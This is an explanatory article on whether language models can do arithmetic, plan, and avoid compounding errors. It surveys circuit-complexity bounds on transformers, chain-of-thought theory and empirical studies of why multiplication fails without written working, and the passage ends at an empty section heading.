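# Arithmetic, planning and error accumulation: three predicted limits of large language models and what became of them

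## The three predictions and how language models produce text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products write by repeating that computation, adding a word or part of a word each time. From 2022 on, several prominent researchers argued that, because these models write this way, they would never do real arithmetic or mathematics, would be unable to plan, and would make errors that multiplied as their answers grew longer. The three arguments depend on different details of how the models work, so this section explains those details first.

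### How a model writes

Language models work on tokens. A token is a word, a part of a word or a short group of digits. In any exchange, software first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with an index number. In English, most tokens are roughly words. Software splits words in other languages into more pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German sentence of 12 words.

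The network then converts each index number into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents the token. The vectors go through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one below. Most current language models use a design called the transformer. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, every token has its own column of layers, and a column can use information from the columns of the tokens before it. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. One run of the network from input to these probabilities is called a forward pass. The designers fix the number of layers when they build the model, so it uses the same number whether the next token is easy or hard to predict.

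The textbook's running example is the phrase "So long and thanks for". The network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A small program outside the network then picks one token. It can take the most probable token, or it can sample, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. If the program picks "all", it adds the word to the end of the text and runs the network again, which now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

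Models that write like this, with each token conditioned on all the text so far, are called autoregressive. The network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change while it writes. The basic loop can add tokens but cannot delete them, so a wrong word stays in the context, and every later token depends on it to some degree. The model can still write later that an earlier sentence was wrong, and how often models do this matters a good deal for the third prediction.

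### Written working, checkable answers and tools

Everything a model writes becomes part of its input, so it can use its own output as scratch paper. The intermediate steps it writes before its answer are called a chain of thought. In 2022 researchers obtained these chains by putting a few worked problems, with the reasoning spelled out, before the real question, and the model then wrote out its own reasoning in the same way. In the university lecture *Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Olev dates the next change to 2024–2026, when developers began training models to do this without being asked.

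Much of the later progress in mathematics came from how models are trained. A model first learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and on pairs of responses that people or other models have ranked. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model by rewarding some of its outputs, in this case on tasks with answers that a program can check. In one of the textbook's problems, a man eats two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8, which makes 48 slices. The model writes out an attempt, a program compares the final number with 48, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make text like the successful attempts more probable. Nobody has to grade the working, and in this basic form nobody does, so an attempt that contains a faulty step but reaches the right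 answer by luck gets the same reward as a sound one.

A reasoning model is one that has been trained this way, mostly by reinforcement learning, and writes long chains of thought before it answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert credits a large step in performance from the end of 2024 onward to reasoning models and to inference-time scaling, which means using more computation while the model is generating. Two ways to do this are writing a longer chain and sampling several responses to the same question.

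In tool use, an outside program does part of a task. The developer gives the model a set of actions it may write, such as a search query or a call to a calculator. When the model writes one, the surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the context as text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the network is still predicting tokens, with the actions added to the tokens it can choose from. But the context now contains text the model did not produce. In one of their examples, a model looks up "Front Row", a piece of Apple software, and the search engine finds no such page but returns similar titles. The model then searches for "Front Row (software)" and gets the information needed.

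A verifier is an outside program that checks whether a step or an answer is valid but does no part of the task itself. Proof checkers do this for mathematics, plan validators for plans, and test suites for computer code. If the verifier rejects an attempt, the model can try again.

### Three predictions

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Math is hard*, a blog post of October 2023, that a language model gets better at arithmetic problems resembling those in its training data without ever learning the procedure for multiplication. He allowed that a hybrid with other kinds of software might work, "but LLMs on their own remain stuck." Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a broader claim in *Objective-Driven AI*, a 2024 lecture at Harvard, where he listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things autoregressive models are not good for. *Efficient numeracy in language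 models through single-token number embeddings*, a 2025 paper, reports that GPT-5's accuracy on the paper's multiplication problems was 14.2% with reasoning at the minimum setting and 97.8% at the maximum.

In computer science, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal, where each action is possible only under certain conditions and changes the situation for the next. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and his group began testing GPT-3 on such problems in the summer of 2022. In a column for Communications of the ACM the following year, he wrote that nothing in the group's studies showed GPT-4 to be capable of producing executable plans "autonomously". He was describing models he had tested, but his reasoning would also apply to their successors. He argued that language models retrieve approximate matches from what they have read,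 and that nothing in their training or use suggests principled reasoning. Reasoning models have since produced valid plans for many problems of the kind GPT-4 failed to solve, though long plans and provably shortest ones remain harder.

LeCun's own best-known argument is that longer answers are more likely to go wrong. He made it on 24 March 2023, in a debate that the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held on whether language models need sensory grounding. If every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as *n* grows. According to an attendee's account, muhtasham (2023), in *A Philosophical Dive into Deep Learning*, he predicted that nobody sensible would use autoregressive models in five years, that is, by 2028. In the Harvard slides a year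 later, LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and PPC Land, a trade news site, reported him repeating that such models "are doomed" in September 2025. Yet long outputs mostly stay coherent, according to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), and models routinely correct themselves partway through.

### One multiplication, three set-ups

Marcus's post contains the multiplication 47,323 × 19,223 = 909,690,029. There are three quite different ways to give a language model this problem, which shows why people in these disputes often argue about different things.

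A network can give the product of 47,323 and 19,223 without writing out intermediate steps. If its tokens hold three digits each, the answer is three tokens, 909, 690 and 029, and the network gets one forward pass for each. It must produce 909 in the first pass, with nothing yet written down. In long multiplication, one multiplies 47,323 by each digit of 19,223 and adds up the five results, but the three largest come to only 908,601,600. Even the first token therefore depends on the smaller terms, and the network's layers must include their effect in that first pass.

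A model can also write out its working. It writes that 47,323 times 3 is 141,969, times 20 is 946,460, times 200 is 9,464,600, times 9,000 is 425,907,000 and times 10,000 is 473,230,000, and then adds the lines one at a time. Each forward pass only has to do a small part of the calculation, because it can use the earlier results in the text. But the longer text leaves more room for mistakes, and a wrong digit in the second line will make the total wrong unless the model corrects it.

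The model can also be one part of a system with tools and verifiers. It writes a calculator call with the two numbers in it, the calculator returns 909690029, and the model copies that into its reply. The model no longer does the multiplication, but it still has to make the right call and copy the result correctly, and it can fail at either. With a verifier, the model would do the multiplication itself, and a program would check the answer and send it back if it was wrong.

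The claim that "language models cannot multiply five-digit numbers" is fair for many networks that answer at once, but false for a good reasoning model and for almost any model with a calculator. It can be true or false of the same model, depending on how the model is used. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, describes tests of GPT-5.4 on identical prompts at reasoning settings from "none" to "high", which varied the amount of written working while keeping the model and questions the same. A score for "GPT-5.4" without the setting would omit what made the difference.

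The critics qualified their claims, though not all in the same way. The model Marcus was discussing had been trained on step-by-step calculations, so his "on their own" includes models that write out their working and excludes only hybrids. Kambhampati's "autonomously" does much the same. In his column in Communications of the ACM, he recommends pairing a language model with an external program that checks its plans, which he calls LLM-Modulo. He distrusts chains of thought because a person who already knows the answer may be steering the model towards it. A reasoning model that succeeds with no tools and no human hints is therefore evidence against both men's claims, but a system that succeeds with the help of a proof checker or a plan validator is not.

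LeCun's target is harder to identify. In the 2024 slides, he objects that autoregressive models have a constant number of computational steps between input and output. That is true of a single forward pass, but a model that writes out its working gets another pass with every token. The formula, however, is about long outputs, and the slides also list tool use among the things these models do badly, which extends the criticism to systems. By the time of the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he had narrowed his claim. He said there is "no search in a pure LLM", and that models that generate many candidate answers for a second network to choose from are "no longer pure LLMs". By that definition, his claim doesn't cover much of what AI companies now run. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) makes a related point about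 the formula. It accepts the algebra but says tests are needed to show whether the formula describes a model working with a verifier, which can go back and try again after an error.

Some cases are hard to place among the three set-ups. A reasoning model is trained using programs that check its answers, but if no such program runs when somebody uses it, it still counts as a model writing out its working. If separate software chooses among twenty sampled answers, the set-up counts as a system, even without a calculator. Commercial products are the hardest to classify, because a chat assistant may call a code interpreter without showing it, so a user who sees a correct multiplication can't tell from the answer alone whether the model or the interpreter computed it.

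## What a transformer can compute in one pass, and what written steps add

A transformer runs through the same number of layers for every token it produces. This limits how many steps, each depending on the one before, it can carry out before writing something down. LeCun's objection about a constant number of computational steps refers to this limit. Since 2022, theorists have worked out which problems the limit probably rules out and how much a model gains by writing intermediate steps. The limit does not rule out multiplying two numbers, at least under the usual assumptions.

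### Following a chain of swaps

Suppose five cups stand in a row, A B C D E, and somebody reads out a list of swaps by position. Swapping positions 1 and 2 gives B A C D E. Swapping 2 and 3 gives B C A D E, swapping 1 and 5 gives E C A D B, and swapping 3 and 4 gives E C D A B. Cup A ends up in position 4. The last swap moved it only because the second had put it in position 3, so what a swap does to cup A depends on where the earlier swaps left it.

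A transformer layer processes all the tokens at once, but it can use only what the layer below has computed. A chain of dependent steps within one pass therefore can't be longer than the number of layers. If the list of swaps doubles in length, the network processes twice as many tokens with the same number of layers.

An eight-layer network can still follow more than eight swaps. One layer can merge neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, the next layer can merge those results, and so on. Merging 128 swaps in pairs takes seven rounds. But longer lists need more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how many rearrangements small transformers could track. The networks had to give the combined result of a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. Two-layer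 networks kept track of about 8 rearrangements, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110, however long the whole sequence was.

The task is difficult because the order matters. Order makes no difference when adding up a list of numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7, so a network can simply count how often each number occurs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on both kinds of task. Shallow networks could learn the remainders at moderate lengths without writing any steps. On rearrangements of five objects, accuracy without written steps mostly stayed around 20%, which is what guessing one position in five would give. Some of these networks were given the correct running result at every position during training, which helped, but they still did far worse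 than networks that wrote out the steps. A lack of information was therefore not the main problem.

### The TC⁰ bound

Complexity theorists describe this kind of computation with circuits. A circuit is a set of connected gates, each of which turns one or more bits into a single bit. An AND gate gives 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if any of them is, and a majority gate if more than half of them are. A NOT gate reverses its input. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that such circuits can solve when the depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Roughly, these are the problems that enough processors working in parallel can solve in a fixed number of rounds.

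Merrill and Sabharwal (*The Parallelism Tradeoff*, 2022) proved that a single pass of a transformer stays within TC⁰ if each number inside the network has about log *n* bits, where *n* is the number of input tokens. The proof replaces the network with a circuit, layer by layer. A function of so few bits has a manageable number of possible inputs, so a circuit of depth 3 can list them all, like a lookup table. Attention, the operation that lets one column use information from others, is harder because it adds up contributions from all *n* tokens, so the circuit needs gates that can count. Each layer of the network adds a fixed amount of circuit depth, and the number of layers is fixed, so the total depth is fixed too.

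The title refers to a trade-off. Developers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because the network processes all the tokens of a passage at once, but this parallelism also keeps each pass shallow. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest, more speculatively, that the trade-off may hold for any architecture.

People often cite the theorem without its conditions. It applies as inputs get longer, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that a transformer might easily solve the same problems on short inputs. It concerns exact solutions, so a network that gets 95% of cases right does not contradict it. It also does not cover a model that takes its own output as input, as all the products in this dispute do when generating text.

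The assumed precision also matters. Real networks use 16 or 32 bits per number, whatever the length of the input. Li and colleagues showed that with a constant number of bits, a pass falls within AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates. Circuits in AC⁰ cannot determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. More precision does not help much. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the TC⁰ bound to levels of precision far beyond anything practical.

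The claim that no single pass can follow arbitrarily long lists of swaps rests on the unproved conjecture that the swap problem lies outside TC⁰. The problem is among the hardest in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. If a TC⁰ circuit could follow swaps of five objects, TC⁰ circuits could solve everything in NC¹, which most complexity theorists believe is false. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that it is not even known whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of all problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some power of the input length.

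The proof of one later limit on multi-layer transformers doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture, but the limit applies only to absurdly long inputs. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) calculates how long a prompt would have to be before the proof guaranteed that real models would fail. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the prompt would need about 10 to the power 10^34.4 tokens.

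Multiplying two whole numbers is in TC⁰. In the long multiplication of 47,323 by 19,223, none of the five rows depends on another, so a circuit can compute them all at the same time. Circuits that can count can also add *n* numbers of *n* bits each at constant depth, despite the carries. Li and colleagues also proved a converse to the TC⁰ bound, showing that transformers with log precision can solve every problem in TC⁰ in one pass if the vectors inside the network may grow with the input. So for numbers of any given length, there are weights with which a transformer would produce each digit of the product without written working.

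If its precision is constant, a transformer cannot multiply numbers of arbitrary length in one pass, because multiplication is outside AC⁰. This limit does not apply to five-digit numbers, so it does not explain why a network that answers without written steps gets a five-digit product wrong. To explain that error, one has to look at what the network learned.

A transformer can do some arithmetic in one pass, but it may not be able to do longer calculations this way. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied systems of linear equations and expressions with many operations and nested brackets, using remainders after division by a prime to keep the numbers small. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can give the answers directly at every length, unless its width grows faster than any power of the length.

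### What written steps add

The problem is much easier for a model that writes out the row of cups after every swap, because each pass only has to read the latest row and the next swap, then write a new row. Since the output goes back in as input, the number of dependent steps can grow with the length of the text. Feng and colleagues call this number the model's effective depth.

They proved that a transformer with five layers and a fixed width can evaluate their expressions at any length, if it does one operation at a time and copies out the rest of the expression after each. Four layers are enough for the equations. They then trained small transformers on a million examples per dataset. Three-layer networks trained on worked solutions were almost always right, including on systems of five equations, where a solution runs to roughly 500 tokens. Networks trained on the answers alone mostly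 stayed below 60% accuracy, even with five layers. A network trained on worked solutions for expressions with up to 15 operations also did well on expressions with 16 to 18, which suggests that it learned some of the procedure.

How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the length of the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes the main cases, and Li and colleagues gave a more precise result for one of them.

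| Written steps for an input of *n* tokens | What a model with log precision can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰ at most |
| About log *n* | Still problems in TC⁰ at most (Li and colleagues) |
| About *n* | Any problem that needs only a fixed number of states to track, including the swaps, and nothing that takes much more than *n*² time (Merrill and Sabharwal) |
| Some power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P (Merrill and Sabharwal) |

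A logarithmic chain adds so little because few such chains are possible. If each step is a 0 or a 1, there are only *n* possible chains of log₂ *n* steps. A circuit can check them all in parallel and select the one the model would have written, so it needs no extra depth.

With about *n* steps, a model can write down the current state after every input token, as with the cups. A device that works like this is a finite automaton. It has a fixed number of possible states, 120 for five cups, and each new state depends only on the previous state and the next input.

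The result for P uses a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can imitate one step of the machine with each token it writes. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the machine's position, the network adds up all the moves so far. It then finds the most recent token that records a write at that position, reads off the symbol and applies the machine's rule. A computation of *n*² steps therefore takes about *n*² tokens. The other half of the proof shows that a transformer limited to a polynomial number of forward passes can't solve problems outside P, because an ordinary computer can carry out each pass in a polynomial number of steps.

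Both halves concern what is possible, and the number of tokens can be very large. For an input of 10,000 tokens, *n*² is 100 million. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running so many passes of a large model is probably not feasible. Their construction also uses an idealised form of attention, which averages exactly over the best-matching tokens, and a slightly altered normalisation step.

Li and colleagues instead had each written token give the output of one gate in a circuit, so that *T* tokens imitate a circuit of *T* gates. This works with constant precision, but the network may differ for each input length, with the circuit's wiring stored in the vectors that mark each token's position. Neither construction looks much like any trained network. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can imitate any Turing machine if the chain can be as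 long as necessary, so the general result probably doesn't depend on idealised attention.

The theory also predicts that a chain helps because it contains intermediate results the network can read back. A row of dots of the same length would give the network more columns but no such results. He and colleagues tested this on their rearrangement task. Networks trained with a full chain were right every time, on sequences of up to 128. When they replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing among 60 options. Networks that wrote down only every second result, or fewer, also did no better than chance.

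Four open reasoning models' accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell by 52 to 60 percentage points when He and colleagues erased their chains of thought and forced them to answer. This supports the view that the chains help the models reach correct answers. It is weaker evidence about what one pass can do, because a model trained to reason may be worse at answering immediately than one trained to answer that way.

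A transformer can also get more sequential steps without writing text. A looped transformer does this by running the same layers several times before it writes a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, a 2025 paper, cites a proof that such loops can do any deterministic computation that a written chain can do in the same number of steps. The number of loops still has to grow with the problem, because a fixed number would only make the network somewhat deeper.

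### How many steps a problem needs

How quickly the necessary chain grows with the size of the problem matters to a user who pays by the token. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) used a simplified model of a transformer to prove minimum chain lengths for several problems. In this model, wherever the text is split in two, each new token can depend on the earlier part only through a small summary of it and a fixed number of its individual tokens.

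Under this restriction, the number of written steps must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input for three problems: deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, finding two numbers in a list that, together with the last one, add up to a multiple of a given number, and deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. Other problems need fewer steps. If each entry in a list names the entry to go to next, the model only has to write as many steps as there are jumps, however long the list is.

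Tomlinson and colleagues then gave the three problems to GPT-5.2, at sizes from 5 to 101. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy soon fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, at any setting, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly linearly with problem size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used far more tokens, between 8,000 and 9,000 on two of the problems at the largest size, and was right only about 75% of the time on the larger strings of 1s and 0s. When they told GPT-5.2 to reason in exactly 50 or 100 words, it did better on the list and route problems than with no reasoning, but worse than with unrestricted reasoning. With 200 words it was almost always right on both.

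Deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s takes a single majority gate, so it is about as easy as anything in TC⁰, yet Tomlinson and colleagues count it as hard because their theory makes different assumptions. The TC⁰ bound allows a pass to combine information from all the tokens as accurately as log precision permits. Tomlinson and colleagues assume that much less of that information gets through, and GPT-5.2's failures without reasoning suggest that their assumption is closer to how trained models behave. Earlier work that they summarise assumes instead that each attention operation picks out exactly one token. Under that assumption, multiplication and telling an odd number of 1s from an even one both need a chain that grows in proportion to the length of the input, although Tomlinson and colleagues count the second problem as easy. A minimum number of steps therefore applies to a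 particular mathematical model of the transformer, not to transformers in general.

### What training finds

All the positive results above show that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their constructions do not establish that training can find them. The negative results are safer to apply in practice, because a network cannot learn what no setting of its weights can represent.

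Besides the rearrangements of five objects, he and colleagues tested a system with 60 elements, A₄ × Z₅. A shallow circuit exists for this system, so a single pass could in principle be right every time, but the networks they trained without chains were right on only a quarter of sequences of length 128. The networks had learned the part of the answer that does not depend on order and got the rest right only by chance.

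Having a chain does not guarantee success either. He and colleagues described the five-object problem in words, as rotations of an object, and gave it to open reasoning models. With its full chain, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time on four rotations and 29% on eight. On longer lists, no model they tried got more than 7.5%. According to the theory, a small transformer could solve all of these problems by writing out each orientation, so the models had the means to solve them but did not use it reliably.

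Reasoning models learn to write out reasoning steps mostly from rewards for correct final answers. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved that, in one simple case, such rewards can teach a step-by-step method that nobody demonstrates. The network receives the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order, along with a starting point on one of them, and has to name the end of that chain. It earns a reward only for the right final answer.

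If enough training examples start near the end of a chain, the network learns to follow the links one by one, and it can then handle longer chains than it trained on. It learns this direct method even though a long, wandering route to the right end would receive the same reward. If these easy examples are too rare, the network behaves much as it did at the start, even after a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

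The proof covers a single-layer network with simplified attention, which is much simpler than a commercial model, but Ran-Milo and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Qwen-based models on mathematical problems. In their simple case, a network trained only on hard examples and one trained with easy examples mixed in have the same architecture and could hold the same weights, so only the difference in training data determines which one learns to follow the chain.

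## Why multiplication fails when the model must answer at once

The TC⁰ bound does not rule out multiplication in a single pass, but most networks trained before 2024 failed at it once the numbers had four or five digits. Critics treated this failure as some of their best evidence. Much of the difficulty comes from the arithmetic itself.

### Places and carries

Schoolchildren multiply row by row. The same calculation can also go place by place (units, tens, hundreds), which is closer to what a network faces when it writes an answer one digit at a time. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, so that 47 has a₀ = 7 and a₁ = 4, and 86 has b₀ = 6 and b₁ = 8. In the notation of Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, each place *k* of the answer needs three quantities:

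- sₖ, the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ for which i + j = k
- cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10, the digit to write down
- rₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) ÷ 10, rounded down, the carry into the next place

Here "mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10, and the carry into the units place is 0. The calculation for 47 × 86 follows.

| Place *k* | Products | sₖ | Carry in | Total | Digit cₖ | Carry out rₖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
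| 0 | 7 × 6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 | 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 × 8 | 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the digits give 4042.

The units digit depends on a single product of two digits. When both numbers have four digits, the thousands digit depends on the sum of four products, plus a carry that depends on six more from the lower places. The ten-thousands digit has only three products, but ten others affect its carry. The carries are also larger than in the addition of two numbers, where a carry is never more than 1. In the four-digit problems used in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026), carries went up to 30.

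A model that writes numbers in the usual order has to start with the digit that this method produces last. For example, 47 × 86 is 4042. The leading digits multiply to 32, and the 8 carried from the tens raises this to 40, which changes the first digit from 3 to 4. Replacing 47 with 46 gives 3956, so changing the last digit of one number can change the first digit of the product.

Writing the units digit first makes the task easier, because the model can then go through the places in order. But the text still doesn't show the carries. After the model writes the 2 of 4042, it has to keep the carried 4 internally or work it out again. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, tested both orders on small networks that multiplied a five-digit number by a single digit. With four attention heads (the units that fetch information from other tokens), accuracy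 was 90.1% in the usual order and 99.3% in reverse. The networks learned products without carries first, and places that both receive a carry and pass one on last. Problems such as 47,134 × 9, where carries run through several places in a row, stayed the hardest.

### The evidence for the prediction

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports arithmetic scores for OpenAI's GPT-3, which saw a few solved problems in its prompt and then had to answer directly. It got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.2% of three-digit ones, about 25% with four digits and under 10% with five. On products of two two-digit numbers it scored 29.2%. Only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions appeared in the training text, so memorization could not explain the successes. GPT-3 also often failed to carry a 1, which Brown and colleagues took as a sign that it was attempting the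 calculation.

GPT-4 could multiply numbers a digit or two longer than earlier models could. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (Shen, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4, asked for products with no further instructions, got 98% right when both numbers had two digits, 59% when both had three, 5% when both had four and none when both had five.

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made a broader case from results like these. They drew each calculation as a graph in which every node is a value, connected by arrows to the values it was computed from. The graph for 7 × 49 starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9, passes through 63 and 28, and ends at 343. The length of the longest path is the number of steps that must be done in sequence. Dividing the number of nodes by that length roughly measures how much work must be done in parallel, and accuracy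 fell as this measure rose.

To test whether the models scored poorly only because they had seen too little arithmetic, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million small multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training on worked solutions gave the same result, as did a much longer training run that cost $50,000. Parts of the calculation were more likely to have appeared in the training data for problems a model got right than for those it got wrong. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of familiar calculations and had not learned a general procedure.

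Their theoretical argument, by contrast, assumes a model that carries out a procedure and sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a calculation has *n* independent parts, each wrong with probability ε, and wrong parts lead to the right total by coincidence with probability at most *c*. The chance of a right answer is then at most c + (1 − c)(1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 5% and *c* is negligible, this limit is 77% for five parts and 36% for twenty. In a second version, each step uses the result of the one before, and *c* is the chance that a correct result follows a wrong one by luck. As the number of steps grows, the upper limit on accuracy falls towards c/(c + ε).

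The conclusion depends heavily on ε, which Dziri and colleagues treat as fixed. With an error rate of 0.01% per part, a twenty-part calculation comes out right 99.8% of the time. They also acknowledge that transformers can in theory express all the tasks they tested. Their argument is about what such models are likely to get wrong, and it does not establish how far better training could lower the error rate.

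Marcus cited the same kind of decline to argue that language models never learn the procedure. His example was MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got 85.16% of five-digit products right and did steadily worse as the problems grew. He compared it with a calculator, which would score 100% at every size because it contains an algorithm for multiplication.

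But a decline with length is weak evidence that a system has no such algorithm. A pupil who understands long multiplication also gets more of the long problems wrong, and the formula of Dziri and colleagues predicts the same decline for any system that follows the procedure with occasional slips. The collapse just beyond the trained sizes supports Marcus better, because slips alone would produce a gradual fall. Some direct evidence also shows that similarity to the training data matters. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, a 2026 paper, compares the answers of Qwen2.5 models with how often each product occurs in a large collection of web text. Small models did clearly better on products that occur there. Larger models depended on this less, though they still had trouble with carries.

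### Which digits go wrong

The errors cluster in the middle digits of the answer. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024), two models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, got the first and last digits of products right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10% on the longer problems.

The last digit is easy because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. The first digit can depend on every carry, as 47 × 86 shows, but a rough estimate is usually enough to guess it. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) gave Llama 2 and Mistral models the problem 592 × 392, which equals 232,064. The models confidently gave 2 as the first digit, although they could not reliably multiply numbers of this size. Rounding to 600 × 400 gives the same first digit, but no such shortcut exists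 for the middle digits.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) connects this with sensitivity, the number of single-digit changes to the input that would change the output. The middle digits of a product are the most sensitive. Earlier work that the paper builds on found that a transformer can compute highly sensitive functions of long inputs only with weights so finely balanced that a small change ruins the result, and training rarely produces such weights. That argument concerns growing input length, so it doesn't by itself explain a failure at four digits.

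Adding many numbers in one step is hard even when the products are already written out. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports a very small model's attempt at 983 × 43. The model got all six partial products right (36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9), but it then had to give the total in one step and wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269. Its training examples had never broken the final addition into steps.

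### One network, trained in different ways

To find out why networks fail at multiplication, Bai and colleagues compared one that fails with one that succeeds. They trained small transformers from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, with the units digit written first. After standard training, which used only the problems and their answers, a two-layer network got less than 1% of products right. About 81% of its individual digits were correct, so a typical answer had one or two wrong digits. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 didn't help, and neither did using 12 layers.

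The successful network had the same two layers but learned by implicit chain of thought, a method in which a model trains with written steps and later answers without them. The method was meant to reduce the number of tokens a model must generate. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), which introduced the idea, reports that the written steps for five-digit multiplication take about seventy tokens. In that first version, one network learned to imitate the internal vectors of another that wrote out its steps.

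Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler way. They first trained a model to write the full working before the answer. Then they deleted the working a few tokens at a time, starting from the left, and continued training after each deletion until the model answered without any working. GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, reached 99% accuracy on nine-digit by nine-digit products. With standard training, it scored 29% on four-digit by four-digit products and 1% on five by five. GPT-4, prompted to answer without steps, scored 4% on four by four.

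Bai and colleagues removed eight tokens of working after each pass through the data. After 13 passes, their two-layer network got every test problem right. By then it was given the same problems as the failed network and wrote only the eight digits of the answer.

To see what the two networks had learned, Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and recorded which output digits responded. In the failed network, the middle digits of the answer did not respond properly to the lower digits of the inputs. They also tried to read the total sₖ + rₖ₋₁, such as the 84 in the tens place of 47 × 86, from each network's internal vectors, which worked much better for the successful network.

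The attention patterns suggest how that network does it. In 8331 × 5015, the hundreds digit depends on the products 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, plus a carry of 1, for a total of 19. While the network is still reading the second number, attention heads in the first layer pick out pairs of digits and store the result at the positions of the tokens being read. To write the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer retrieve the pairs they need from those positions, including the ones that determine the carry. The failed network had no comparable attention patterns.

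The model's training got stuck partway. The model learned the first two digits and the last quickly and the third more slowly, but it never learned the next four. Nearly all the remaining error then came from those four digits, so training adjusted the weights almost entirely to correct them, but the error stopped falling. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small adjustment improves, even though much better settings exist further away.

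They tested this explanation by adding a task to standard training. A small extra output, attached to two attention heads in the second layer, was trained to predict the total sₖ + rₖ₋₁ for every digit of the answer. Without seeing any written steps, the network reached 99% accuracy, again with two layers.

### Learning and capacity

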